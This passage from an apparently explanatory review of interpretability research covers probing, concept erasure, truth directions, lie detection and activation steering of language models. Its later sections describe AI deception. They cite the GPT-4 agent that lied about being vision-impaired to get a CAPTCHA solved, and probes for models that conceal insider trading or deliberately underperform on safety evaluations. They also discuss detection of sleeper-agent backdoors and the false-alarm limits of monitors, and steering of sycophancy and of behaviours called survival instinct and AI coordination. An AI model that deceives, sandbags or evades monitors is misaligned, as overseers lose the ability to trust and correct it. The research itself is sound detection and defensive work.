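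Two papers from 2026 try to avoid this problem. *MANCE* (2026) assumes that natural activations lie on a manifold, a curved surface within the larger space, and predicts that edits that stay on this surface will erase a concept just as well and do less harm to other concepts. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai and Ravfogel (2026) train a network to compress and rebuild each representation while receiving the concept's value separately. They report a better balance of erasure and usefulness than competing methods across several datasets and language models. They can also convert a representation from one gender to another by supplying a different value. They describe the field as divided between linear methods, whose guarantees cover only linear probes, and nonlinear methods, which erase more but lack formal guarantees.

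### What a probe learns for itself

All these tests rely on probes, and a flexible probe may learn the task itself instead of extracting the answer from the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the representations of ELMo, a text encoder that predates BERT. They also created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

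| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large nonlinear one can memorise nearly anything, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Memorising individual words cannot explain the gender results, because Gonen and Goldberg, like Ravfogel and colleagues, tested their classifier on words it had not seen in training.

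In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues objected that control tasks are best solved by pure memorisation, whereas in real language a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.5% on random tags and so looked unselective, although another test had suggested the opposite. The researchers therefore questioned whether success on random tags comes from the probe alone. A representation that makes words easy to identify also makes their tags easier to memorise, which is how Hewitt and Liang themselves explained the difference between ELMo's layers.

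Researchers have since adapted the idea to other settings. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning would work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could have succeeded by recognising position alone. To control for this, the study shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes did better on real labels than on shuffled ones.

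### Erasing a property to see whether a model uses it

A selective probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses linguistic properties by removing them one at a time from its last layer with INLP, then measuring how often it still predicted the correct word. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. They also gave BERT the erased labels back and retrained its output layer to see whether losing that property could account for any drop in accuracy.

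In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and without any erasure it predicted that word correctly about 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (fine) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
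| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between how accurately a probe could read a property and how much erasing it mattered (p = 0.87). But with only six properties, even a fairly strong correlation would not have been significant. Phrase boundaries are better evidence that a property can be readable without mattering, because probes could read them well above chance, yet erasing them did no harm. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage.

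The result for phrase boundaries also applies only to the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information in earlier layers. When they hid the word from BERT, as in its training, erasing phrase boundaries from the last layer reduced accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points, and erasing them from the middle layers had the largest effect.

LEACE's inventors later repeated the part-of-speech experiment with 18 tags, one layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions, and probes could still do better than guessing, while LEACE removed only 17. Even with this much better method of erasure, decoding and use did not match. Erasing part of speech did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, although probes read it best in earlier layers. Elazar and colleagues had also found layer 11 to be the most important for coarse part of speech when the word was visible.

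The same researchers then used LEACE to erase part of speech from every layer of larger language models. This raised the prediction error of the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces had no effect. An older, less precise method raised the error to 3.24, which would overstate how much LLaMA depends on part of speech. Even LEACE may be too imprecise to measure this dependence, because it raised the error of the largest Pythia model they tested to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 from guessing by token frequency alone.

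Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021; journal version 2022) recommends interventions for measuring whether a model uses a property, and control tasks for probing properties of words. It is less clear how to apply control tasks to whole sentences, so for those the review recommends control datasets. Every training example in a control dataset has the same value of the property, so knowing it cannot help the model. Ravichander and colleagues found that probes could sometimes detect such a property anyway. But Belinkov also describes an experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's activations. The adjustment made the model better at matching verbs to their subjects, so the probe had found something the model used.

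## Truth and falsehood of statements

A language model may write something false even when its activations contain the information needed to reject it. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites an agent based on GPT-4 that claimed to be vision-impaired so that a person would solve a CAPTCHA for it. The agent had just written in its private notes that it should not reveal it was a robot. If truth is a direction in activation space, researchers could use that direction to detect such lies, and perhaps to make models more truthful.

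### Learning the direction from labelled statements

Marks and Tegmark studied Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using short statements whose truth is not in dispute. Some place a city in a country, some translate a Spanish word and some compare two numbers. To decide where to look for a truth direction, they asked the 13-billion-parameter model whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true, and swapped in activations from a run with "Toronto" instead. The swaps affected the model's answer at the city's name, at the end of the statement and at the positions that already encoded the answer, so they looked for the direction at the end of the statement.

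The usual way to train a linear probe is logistic regression, which computes

p(true) = σ(θ · h + b)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the direction θ and the offset b until true statements get probabilities near 1 and false ones get probabilities near 0. Marks and Tegmark compared this with the difference in means, and they explain why the two can disagree. Suppose a network writes truth along (1, 0) and formality along (1, 1), and formality varies independently of truth. On average, formality cancels out, so the difference in means is (1, 0). But a reading along (1, 0) also picks up formality, whereas a reading along (1, −1) does not, so logistic regression moves towards (1, −1). This is a better direction for reading but a worse one for steering, because adding (1, −1) is the same as adding two units of truth and removing one of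 formality. (With enough data, and equal spread in both classes, logistic regression finds the direction called a in the LEACE formula.)

In the two larger models, both methods classified statements about equally well, and their probes transferred to new topics. Probes trained only on number comparisons were over 95% accurate on Spanish translations. The probes were not simply detecting likely text. The 70-billion-parameter model tends to assign higher probability to true statements about cities than to false ones, but for negated statements it tends to assign higher probability to the false ones, since "France" is a likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the data sets where truth and likelihood diverge.

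### Learning it without labels

Labels are a limitation for anyone who wants to know what a model represents as true on questions that people cannot answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies only on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It works as follows:

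1. Turn each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the activations for both. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text, so that the final word is harder to read.
3. Train a probe that gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, by minimising the sum of two losses:

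consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Suppose the readings for "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are not mammals" are 2.2 and −1.4, which σ converts to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04. The table compares these losses with those for other possible outputs.

| p⁺ (cats are mammals) | p⁻ (cats are not mammals) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
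|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Without the confidence loss, a probe could minimise the remaining loss by outputting 0.5 for every statement, and without the consistency loss it could do so by outputting 0. The last row has the same total as the first, although its values for the cat statements are reversed. CCS therefore finds an axis but does not identify which end is "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50%.

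CCS was 71.2% accurate on average across five models and ten data sets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to have still represented the right answers while giving wrong ones, but Burns and colleagues noticed that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the prompt may have lowered accuracy just because it was unusual.

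### Making a model accept false statements

To test whether models use these directions, Marks and Tegmark showed LLaMA-2 two labelled Spanish translations and then a third, which it had to label TRUE or FALSE. They added the truth direction to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracted it for true ones. The directions came from other topics, such as cities. Let D be the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. For false statements, the size of the effect is

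(D after adding − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

If D is −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and the addition raises D for false statements to 0.4, the effect is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. An effect of 1 means that, after the addition, the model labels false statements as true with the same confidence as true ones. The table shows the effects of directions learned from statements about cities and their negations.

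| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

Across four training sets, the difference in means had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons, although all the probes classified the translations about equally well. A probe's accuracy therefore does not reliably show which direction a model uses.

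These large effects may reflect how likely the text is rather than whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark also computed a direction from the difference in mean activations between likely and unlikely text that made no factual claims. Adding and subtracting this direction had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13-billion-parameter model, nearly as large as those of some truth directions. The test used only affirmative statements about translations, for which truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95. The correlation is −0.89 for negated statements, so repeating the intervention on those would have helped distinguish the effects of truth from those of likelihood.

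### Making a model's own answers more truthful

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to improve the answers that models generate. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. On LLaMA-7B, probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's answers, which suggested that the model contained information that it didn't use in its answers.

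They trained a separate linear probe on the output of every attention head. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best was 83.3% accurate. They then selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For every token the model generated, they added α · s · θ to the output of each selected head, where θ is the head's truthful direction, s is the standard deviation of its activations along θ, and α is a strength they set to 15 after trying several values.

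The main score multiplies the rate of truthful answers by the rate of informative ones, because a model could be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment". The intervention raised this score from 30.5% to 43.5% for LLaMA-7B. It also raised the scores of two chat models based on LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% for Vicuna. Putting example answers in the prompt raised LLaMA-7B's score more, to 49.5%, and combining the two methods raised it to 51.4%.

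In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, where the score without intervention was again 30.5%, the choice of direction made a large difference:

| Direction added | Score |
|---|---|
| Random | 31.2% |
| CCS | 33.4% |
| Probe weights | 34.8% |
| Difference in means | 42.3% |

The results with random directions show that disturbing the heads is not enough alone. The difference in means did best, as it did in Marks and Tegmark's tests and in most of the comparisons that Wehner and colleagues collected.

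Li and colleagues also applied the TruthfulQA directions, without adjusting them, to three other sets of questions. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. These gains are small, but they make it less likely that the directions capture only a quirk of TruthfulQA.

The intervention raised Vicuna's rate of truthful answers from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined score rose less, which implies that the rate of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. Truth directions may overlap with those of other concepts. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 32 pairs of opposites, including "true" and "untrue". When they moved a word along one of these directions, the model also rated it differently on the others, and the change was larger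 for directions at a smaller angle to the first. The study used single words, not statements, but the same could happen when someone steers a model towards truth.

### Failures on negated statements

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested whether truth probes work on negated statements. Their probes were small neural networks trained on LLaMA-30B's activations for statements about animals, cities and other topics. Accuracy was 82.6% on scientific facts, a topic left out of the training, but fell to 40.8%, worse than guessing, when the facts were negated, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They then added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated facts reached only 53 to 60%, depending on the layer.

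CCS did no better, with an accuracy between 50 and 57% on pairs of statements and their negations. In the last layer, the average probability of truth was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, so the probe had learned to detect negation. Subtracting the averages did not prevent this as it should have, probably because these probes had a hidden layer, and equal averages stop only linear probes from detecting negation.

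### Rival properties

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that the problem would remain even if probes could handle negation. To train and test a probe, researchers need statements they can label with confidence. For such statements, "true" almost always coincides with "true and commonly believed" and "true and easy to verify online". A probe that detected either of these instead of truth would score very well but might fail on questions whose answers people do not know, where a lie detector would be most useful. Marks and Tegmark concede that their own statements are too simple to distinguish truth from common belief.

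CCS does not require labels, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that its losses can be zero for any yes-or-no property of the questions, not just truth. One such property is having more than five words. If p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for each question with more than five words, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for every other question, the two probabilities always sum to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so both losses are zero. The theorem does not show that a linear probe can compute this property from the activations, or that training will find it. Whether CCS finds truth therefore depends on which properties stand out in the activations.

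Farquhar and colleagues showed that other properties can easily stand out more than truth. They had Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Two standard unsupervised methods, PCA and k-means clustering, then mostly detected the added word, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. CCS identified the added word perfectly in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values.

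In a more realistic test, the prompt included a randomly positive or negative opinion from a character called Alice. All the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another test, the prompt only described Alice's general views, and almost half of the CCS probes still learned to predict what Alice would say where those views applied. This is a serious problem for lie detection, because a person's beliefs are about as consistent as the facts, and language models often have to represent people's beliefs. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a different normalisation to keep prominent but irrelevant properties from misleading CCS. Even if that works, the losses would still fit many properties other than truth.

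### A second dimension for negation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failures on negated statements by saying that truth occupies a plane instead of a line. In their model, the activation at the end of a statement is approximately

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements, while t_P reverses for negated statements.

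| Statement | Activation minus μ |
|---|---|
| The moon orbits the Earth. | t_G + t_P |
| The moon orbits Mars. | −t_G − t_P |
| The moon does not orbit Mars. | t_G − t_P |
| The moon does not orbit the Earth. | −t_G + t_P |

A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction t_G + t_P. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, the probe's reading on a true negated statement is ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖², relative to the topic's average. If the two are equally long, the reading is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If t_P is longer, the reading is negative and the probe classifies true negated statements as false. This reversal would explain accuracies below 50%, such as those Levinstein and Herrmann found.

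Marks and Tegmark had suggested that t_P might represent how closely two things are associated, such as Beijing and China. Close association correlates with truth in affirmative statements but with falsehood in negated ones. They also found that "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model.

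Bürger and colleagues tested their model on LLaMA3-8B with statements on six topics. They averaged the activations for true and false statements within each topic and applied PCA. The first two components explained over 60% of the variation and roughly matched t_G and t_P. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or" did not produce a substantial third component. They found the same structure in Gemma-7B and LLaMA2-13B.

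They then built a classifier from t_G and trained it, CCS and logistic regression on both affirmative and negated statements.

| Test | Classifier using t_G | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics absent from training | 93.9% | 94.5% | 82.3% |
| Statements with "and" or "or" | 75.1% | 70.2% | 69.7% |
| Replies in role-play scenarios | 95% | 79% | 73% |

On new topics, logistic regression did just as well once its training data included negated statements. The clearest advantage was in the role-play scenarios, where the model had to answer as, for example, an estate agent with a reason to hide termites, but that test had only 104 replies, all clear-cut lies or truths. Every method had mediocre accuracy on statements with "and" or "or". When Bürger and colleagues removed both directions, a linear probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, so the model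 also has directions that track truth only within a topic.

Later work suggests that two dimensions may be too few, or that the second is not always about negation. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) trained probes with separate directions for "true" and "false" and found that the two were not opposites. They measured the pair's effective rank, which is 1 if both directions lie on one axis and 2 if they are perpendicular and equally long. It was 1.73 for one kind of probe and 1.93 for the kind that generalised better. A low score on the "true" direction therefore need not mean that a model represents a statement as false.

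*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared a single axis with a full linear probe on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. It used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. The single axis scored 0.938 and the probe 0.989. With shuffled labels, the axis averaged 0.588, so it had picked up a real signal, but the probe used information that the axis missed.

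### From false statements to deception

Even a reliable truth direction would not detect all deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, points out that one can deceive without saying anything false. For example, someone selling a damp house might answer a question about damp by saying that a surveyor visited last month. A probe trained to recognise false statements has no falsehood to detect in such an answer. Berger tested three open models and found that some reliably deceived without saying anything false.

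One response is to train probes on deception itself. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on two kinds of data, instructions to be honest or deceptive and answers in simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on more realistic cases, in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. Such probes may learn features of the training scenarios, much as truth probes learned features of affirmative statements. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports failures on role-play and reliance on spurious correlations, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for detectors targeted at particular kinds of deception.

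The sleeper-agent probe by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic still has the most impressive score, an AUROC above 99%. Its training prompts contained no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour, and the method worked well across several base models and triggers. But AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks examples, and a monitor also needs a threshold for flagging them. Suppose one response in 10,000 is harmful, and a threshold catches every harmful response but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The monitor would then raise about 100 false alarms for each harmful response it caught.

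Many directions separate triggered activations from ordinary ones, so such a detector can work even if no one knows how the model produces the behaviour. But a different prompt or further training could break the link between the detector's reading and the behaviour, and without a causal account it is hard to predict when this will happen.

A planted behaviour may also be unusually easy to detect. Sleeper agents learn to behave one way when the trigger is present and very differently when it is absent, and this training may itself push the two sets of activations apart. Deception that arises in other ways may not have such a clear trigger. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues likewise suggest that the probe may have succeeded because the test model was too simple.

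However, training a model to lie does not always make its lies easy to detect. *Did You Lie?*, a study published on the forum LessWrong, trained 13 reasoning models to lie and checked their written reasoning for evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. When a prompt told models to lie, detectors worked better on more capable models. When models lied because of training, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. Sleeper agents may be easier to detect because they switch between two modes, so a probe only has to identify which mode the model is in. To detect lies in general, a probe has to pick up a mismatch between what a model says and what it represents as true.

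## Sycophancy and other assistant behaviours

Chat models sometimes tell users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate, which researchers call sycophancy. Training on human ratings may cause this by teaching a model to sound good to its user. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tried to increase and decrease sycophancy and six other behaviours with steering vectors. Many later papers cite this work as Rimsky and colleagues. Their method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), is a form of the difference in means, and most research on the reliability of steering has tested CAA or a similar method.

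### Contrastive activation addition

CAA works as follows:

1. Take a question with two possible answers, A and B, one of which shows the behaviour. In one sycophancy question, a committed Sikh asks the model which it agrees with more: that Sikh teachings are essential for spiritual fulfilment, or that they are one path among several.
2. Run the model on the question twice, once ending with the letter of the sycophantic answer and once with the other letter.
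3. Record the residual stream at that letter in one layer, and subtract the second activation from the first.
4. Average the differences over many questions (1,000 for sycophancy). In symbols, v = (1/n) Σ [h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)], where xᵢ is a question, yᵢ⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour and yᵢ⁻ is the other answer.
5. While the model writes a reply, add αv in that layer at every position after the user's prompt. A positive α should make the reply more sycophantic and a negative α less.

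Because the two texts differ only in their last letter, most of the information about the question in their activations cancels out. The difference between the letters cancels only when averaged over questions, and only if the sycophantic answer is A about as often as B. It makes sense to measure activations at the letter because the model usually goes on to justify that answer. When Panickssery and colleagues supplied the sycophantic letter, Llama 2 argued for that answer even when it would normally disagree.

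To choose the layer, they tested every layer at steering strengths of α = 1 and α = −1 and measured how much the answers to 50 new questions changed. The effect was largest around layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter chat model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter one. They gave the vectors for all seven behaviours the same length, so that a strength of 1 would mean the same for each, and kept strengths low because stronger steering made the writing worse. They chose the layer using the same 50 questions they used to report the multiple-choice results, so those results may be slightly inflated.

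### Effects on seven behaviours

The table shows the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter model assigned to the answer matching the behaviour, and GPT-4's ratings, from 0 to 10, of the 7-billion-parameter model's written replies.

| Behaviour | Multiple choice: subtract / none / add | Written replies: subtract / none / add |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 / 0.22 / 0.39 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 |
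| Accepting correction | 0.45 / 0.57 / 0.83 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 / 0.54 / 0.78 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 / 0.49 / 0.66 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 / 0.35 / 0.63 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 / 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.56 / 0.78 / 0.86 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

(Despite its name, a high "survival instinct" score means that the model accepts being shut down.)

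Four of the seven behaviours changed in the intended direction on both tests, whether the researchers added or subtracted the vector, but sycophancy was not among them. On multiple-choice questions, adding its vector made the sycophantic answer slightly less likely, and so did subtracting it. The smaller model showed the same pattern, with the probability falling from 0.69 to 0.62 and 0.54. Written replies did become more sycophantic, but their rating was still low, at 1.26 out of 10. Stronger steering could markedly change individual replies. With α = 2, the smaller model called eating only dessert "a great idea", and with α = −2 it advised against it.

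*PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses CAA as a baseline and aims to increase or reduce sycophancy, with an effect that grows steadily with steering strength. The multiple-choice results show why such control would be useful.

Panickssery and colleagues also compared the vectors with system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. On the multiple-choice questions, adding the vector raised the probability of the target behaviour more than a prompt did for four of the seven behaviours. The prompt raised it more for sycophancy (0.67 against 0.60 with the vector), refusal and immediate rewards. Using both together gave the highest probability for five behaviours. The researchers tried only a few prompts, so better ones might have changed these results.

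They also trained the 7-billion-parameter model to choose sycophantic answers, and its written replies were then rated 0 for sycophancy. They interpret this as a failure to generalise from multiple-choice questions to writing. But the trained model chose the sycophantic answer on only 44% of the multiple-choice test questions, so it had not learned the behaviour even in that format.

To measure side effects, they used MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and reduced each question to two options. The 13-billion-parameter model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering, 0.64 with the sycophancy vector added and 0.58 with it subtracted. They consider such changes insignificant. But guessing between two options gives 0.50, so subtraction removed 0.05 of the model's 0.13 advantage over guessing. Someone who wanted a less sycophantic assistant would use subtraction.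 Subtracting the vector slightly improved the model's score on TruthfulQA, from 0.60 to 0.62, while adding it reduced the score to 0.57.

### Inputs on which steering backfires

To measure how much the effect of steering differs between inputs, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, applied CAA to 40 datasets covering personality, political views and attitudes to AI risk. They used two chat models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Qwen 1.5 with 14 billion. For each input, they measured

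m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

where a logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. They computed m at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope of this line is the "steerability". If m rises steadily from −1 to 2 over that range, for example, the steerability is 1. If the slope is negative, the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

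In every dataset, steerability varied widely between inputs and was negative for some, meaning the vector had the opposite of its intended effect. In several datasets, this happened for almost half the inputs. Tan and colleagues checked whether another layer would work better for the worst datasets, but the one they had chosen was best for almost all of them.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. A vector could work better when the target answer was B rather than A, or "Yes" rather than "No", even though the training data contained equal numbers of each. The favoured letter differed between datasets, so no single correction would fix the problem. These biases explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

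Tan and colleagues then took vectors learned under an ordinary system prompt and tested them under prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompt usually remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but steering was weaker on average. Vectors tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. The correlation between the change in behaviour and the success of the transfer was weak (−0.26 and −0.46), but the pattern is still a drawback because people often use steering to get behaviour that a model does not normally show.

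Behaviours that were easy to steer in one of the two models tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. A behaviour may be hard to steer because its questions are poor, or because models do not represent it as a single direction.

### Geometric signs of failure

Braun looked for properties of the activations that predict which vectors will fail, using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and 36 datasets from the same collection. Steering moved about a third of inputs the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

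One predictor was how well the differences from individual question pairs agree with their average. This agreement can be measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) are just as long, but their average is (1, 0) and each has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with it, so the steering vector describes neither pair well. Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement was associated with larger effects and fewer backfires.

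The other predictor was how well the vector separates the two kinds of answer. Braun projected the activations onto the line through the two averages and computed

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √[(var₊ + var₋)/2]

which is the distance between the averages relative to the spread around them. For easily steered behaviours the two groups were clearly separate along this line, while for others they overlapped. Braun concludes that steering fails when a behaviour has no consistent direction, so adding the same vector to every activation cannot produce it reliably.

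This explanation is plausible, but a comparison of seven kinds of training prompt complicates it. Some prompts included instructions to show or avoid the behaviour, some included five worked examples, and some left out the answer letter. Instructions and examples made the individual differences agree much more closely, yet no kind of prompt was consistently better for steering. An instruction probably adds much the same vector to every pair's difference, which increases agreement without making the steering vector describe the behaviour any better. High agreement is therefore a useful sign when comparing behaviours under one prompt format, but may mislead when comparing formats.

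Braun also trained linear classifiers on 500 activations from each kind of answer, and the classifiers separated the two kinds without overlap, even for a behaviour that was hard to steer. This does not show that the model represents the behaviour linearly, because a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, even if their labels are random.

Using more data is unlikely to help much. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the experiments, reports that vectors made from 5 to 30 examples varied widely, but those made from 200 to 500 were almost identical (cosine similarity above 0.99). The vectors that backfired on a third of inputs were already made from 250 examples.

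### Where to read the activations

CAA reads activations after the model has received an answer. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is the best place to read them. They tried to make three models mention particular things (such as cats or coffee), adopt a style, refuse requests or write readable nonsense. The text they read activations from contained an instruction to show the behaviour, an answer that showed it, or both. They used either the last token's activation or the average over all tokens.

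For each source, they tried many layers and strengths and kept the best result. A reply counted as a success only if it showed the behaviour and remained readable. Strong steering often makes replies unreadable, and these replies counted as failures.

| Source text | Activation | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Last token | 33.6% | 50.6% | 58.6% | 47.6% |
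| Prompt only | Average | 16.4% | 40.0% | 43.5% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | Last token | 6.0% | 21.0% | 47.3% | 24.8% |
| Prompt and answer | Average | 23.1% | 52.7% | 52.1% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | Last token | 7.8% | 24.1% | 33.0% | 21.6% |
| Answer only | Average | 11.9% | 19.3% | 28.1% | 19.8% |

Text that already showed the behaviour was a poor source of activations when the instruction that produced it was left out. Ye and colleagues conclude that the most useful activations come just before the model produces the behaviour, when they reflect what it is about to do. They also tested prompts that combined an instruction with three examples and stopped just before the target behaviour would appear. The last token of these prompts was the best source for all three models. They also propose "tail subtraction", which subtracts the activation for the same ending without the earlier instruction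 or examples, and report that it improves on ordinary contrasts.

These results seem to conflict with Braun's, which showed no clear advantage in leaving out the answer. The likely reason is that Braun used single letters or words as answers. A model that has just received the letter B has not yet explained its choice, so even CAA's activations come before most of the behaviour. Ye and colleagues used complete answers, which leave the model little to do. They also tested freely written replies, while Braun measured only the choice between two answers.

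### AxBench

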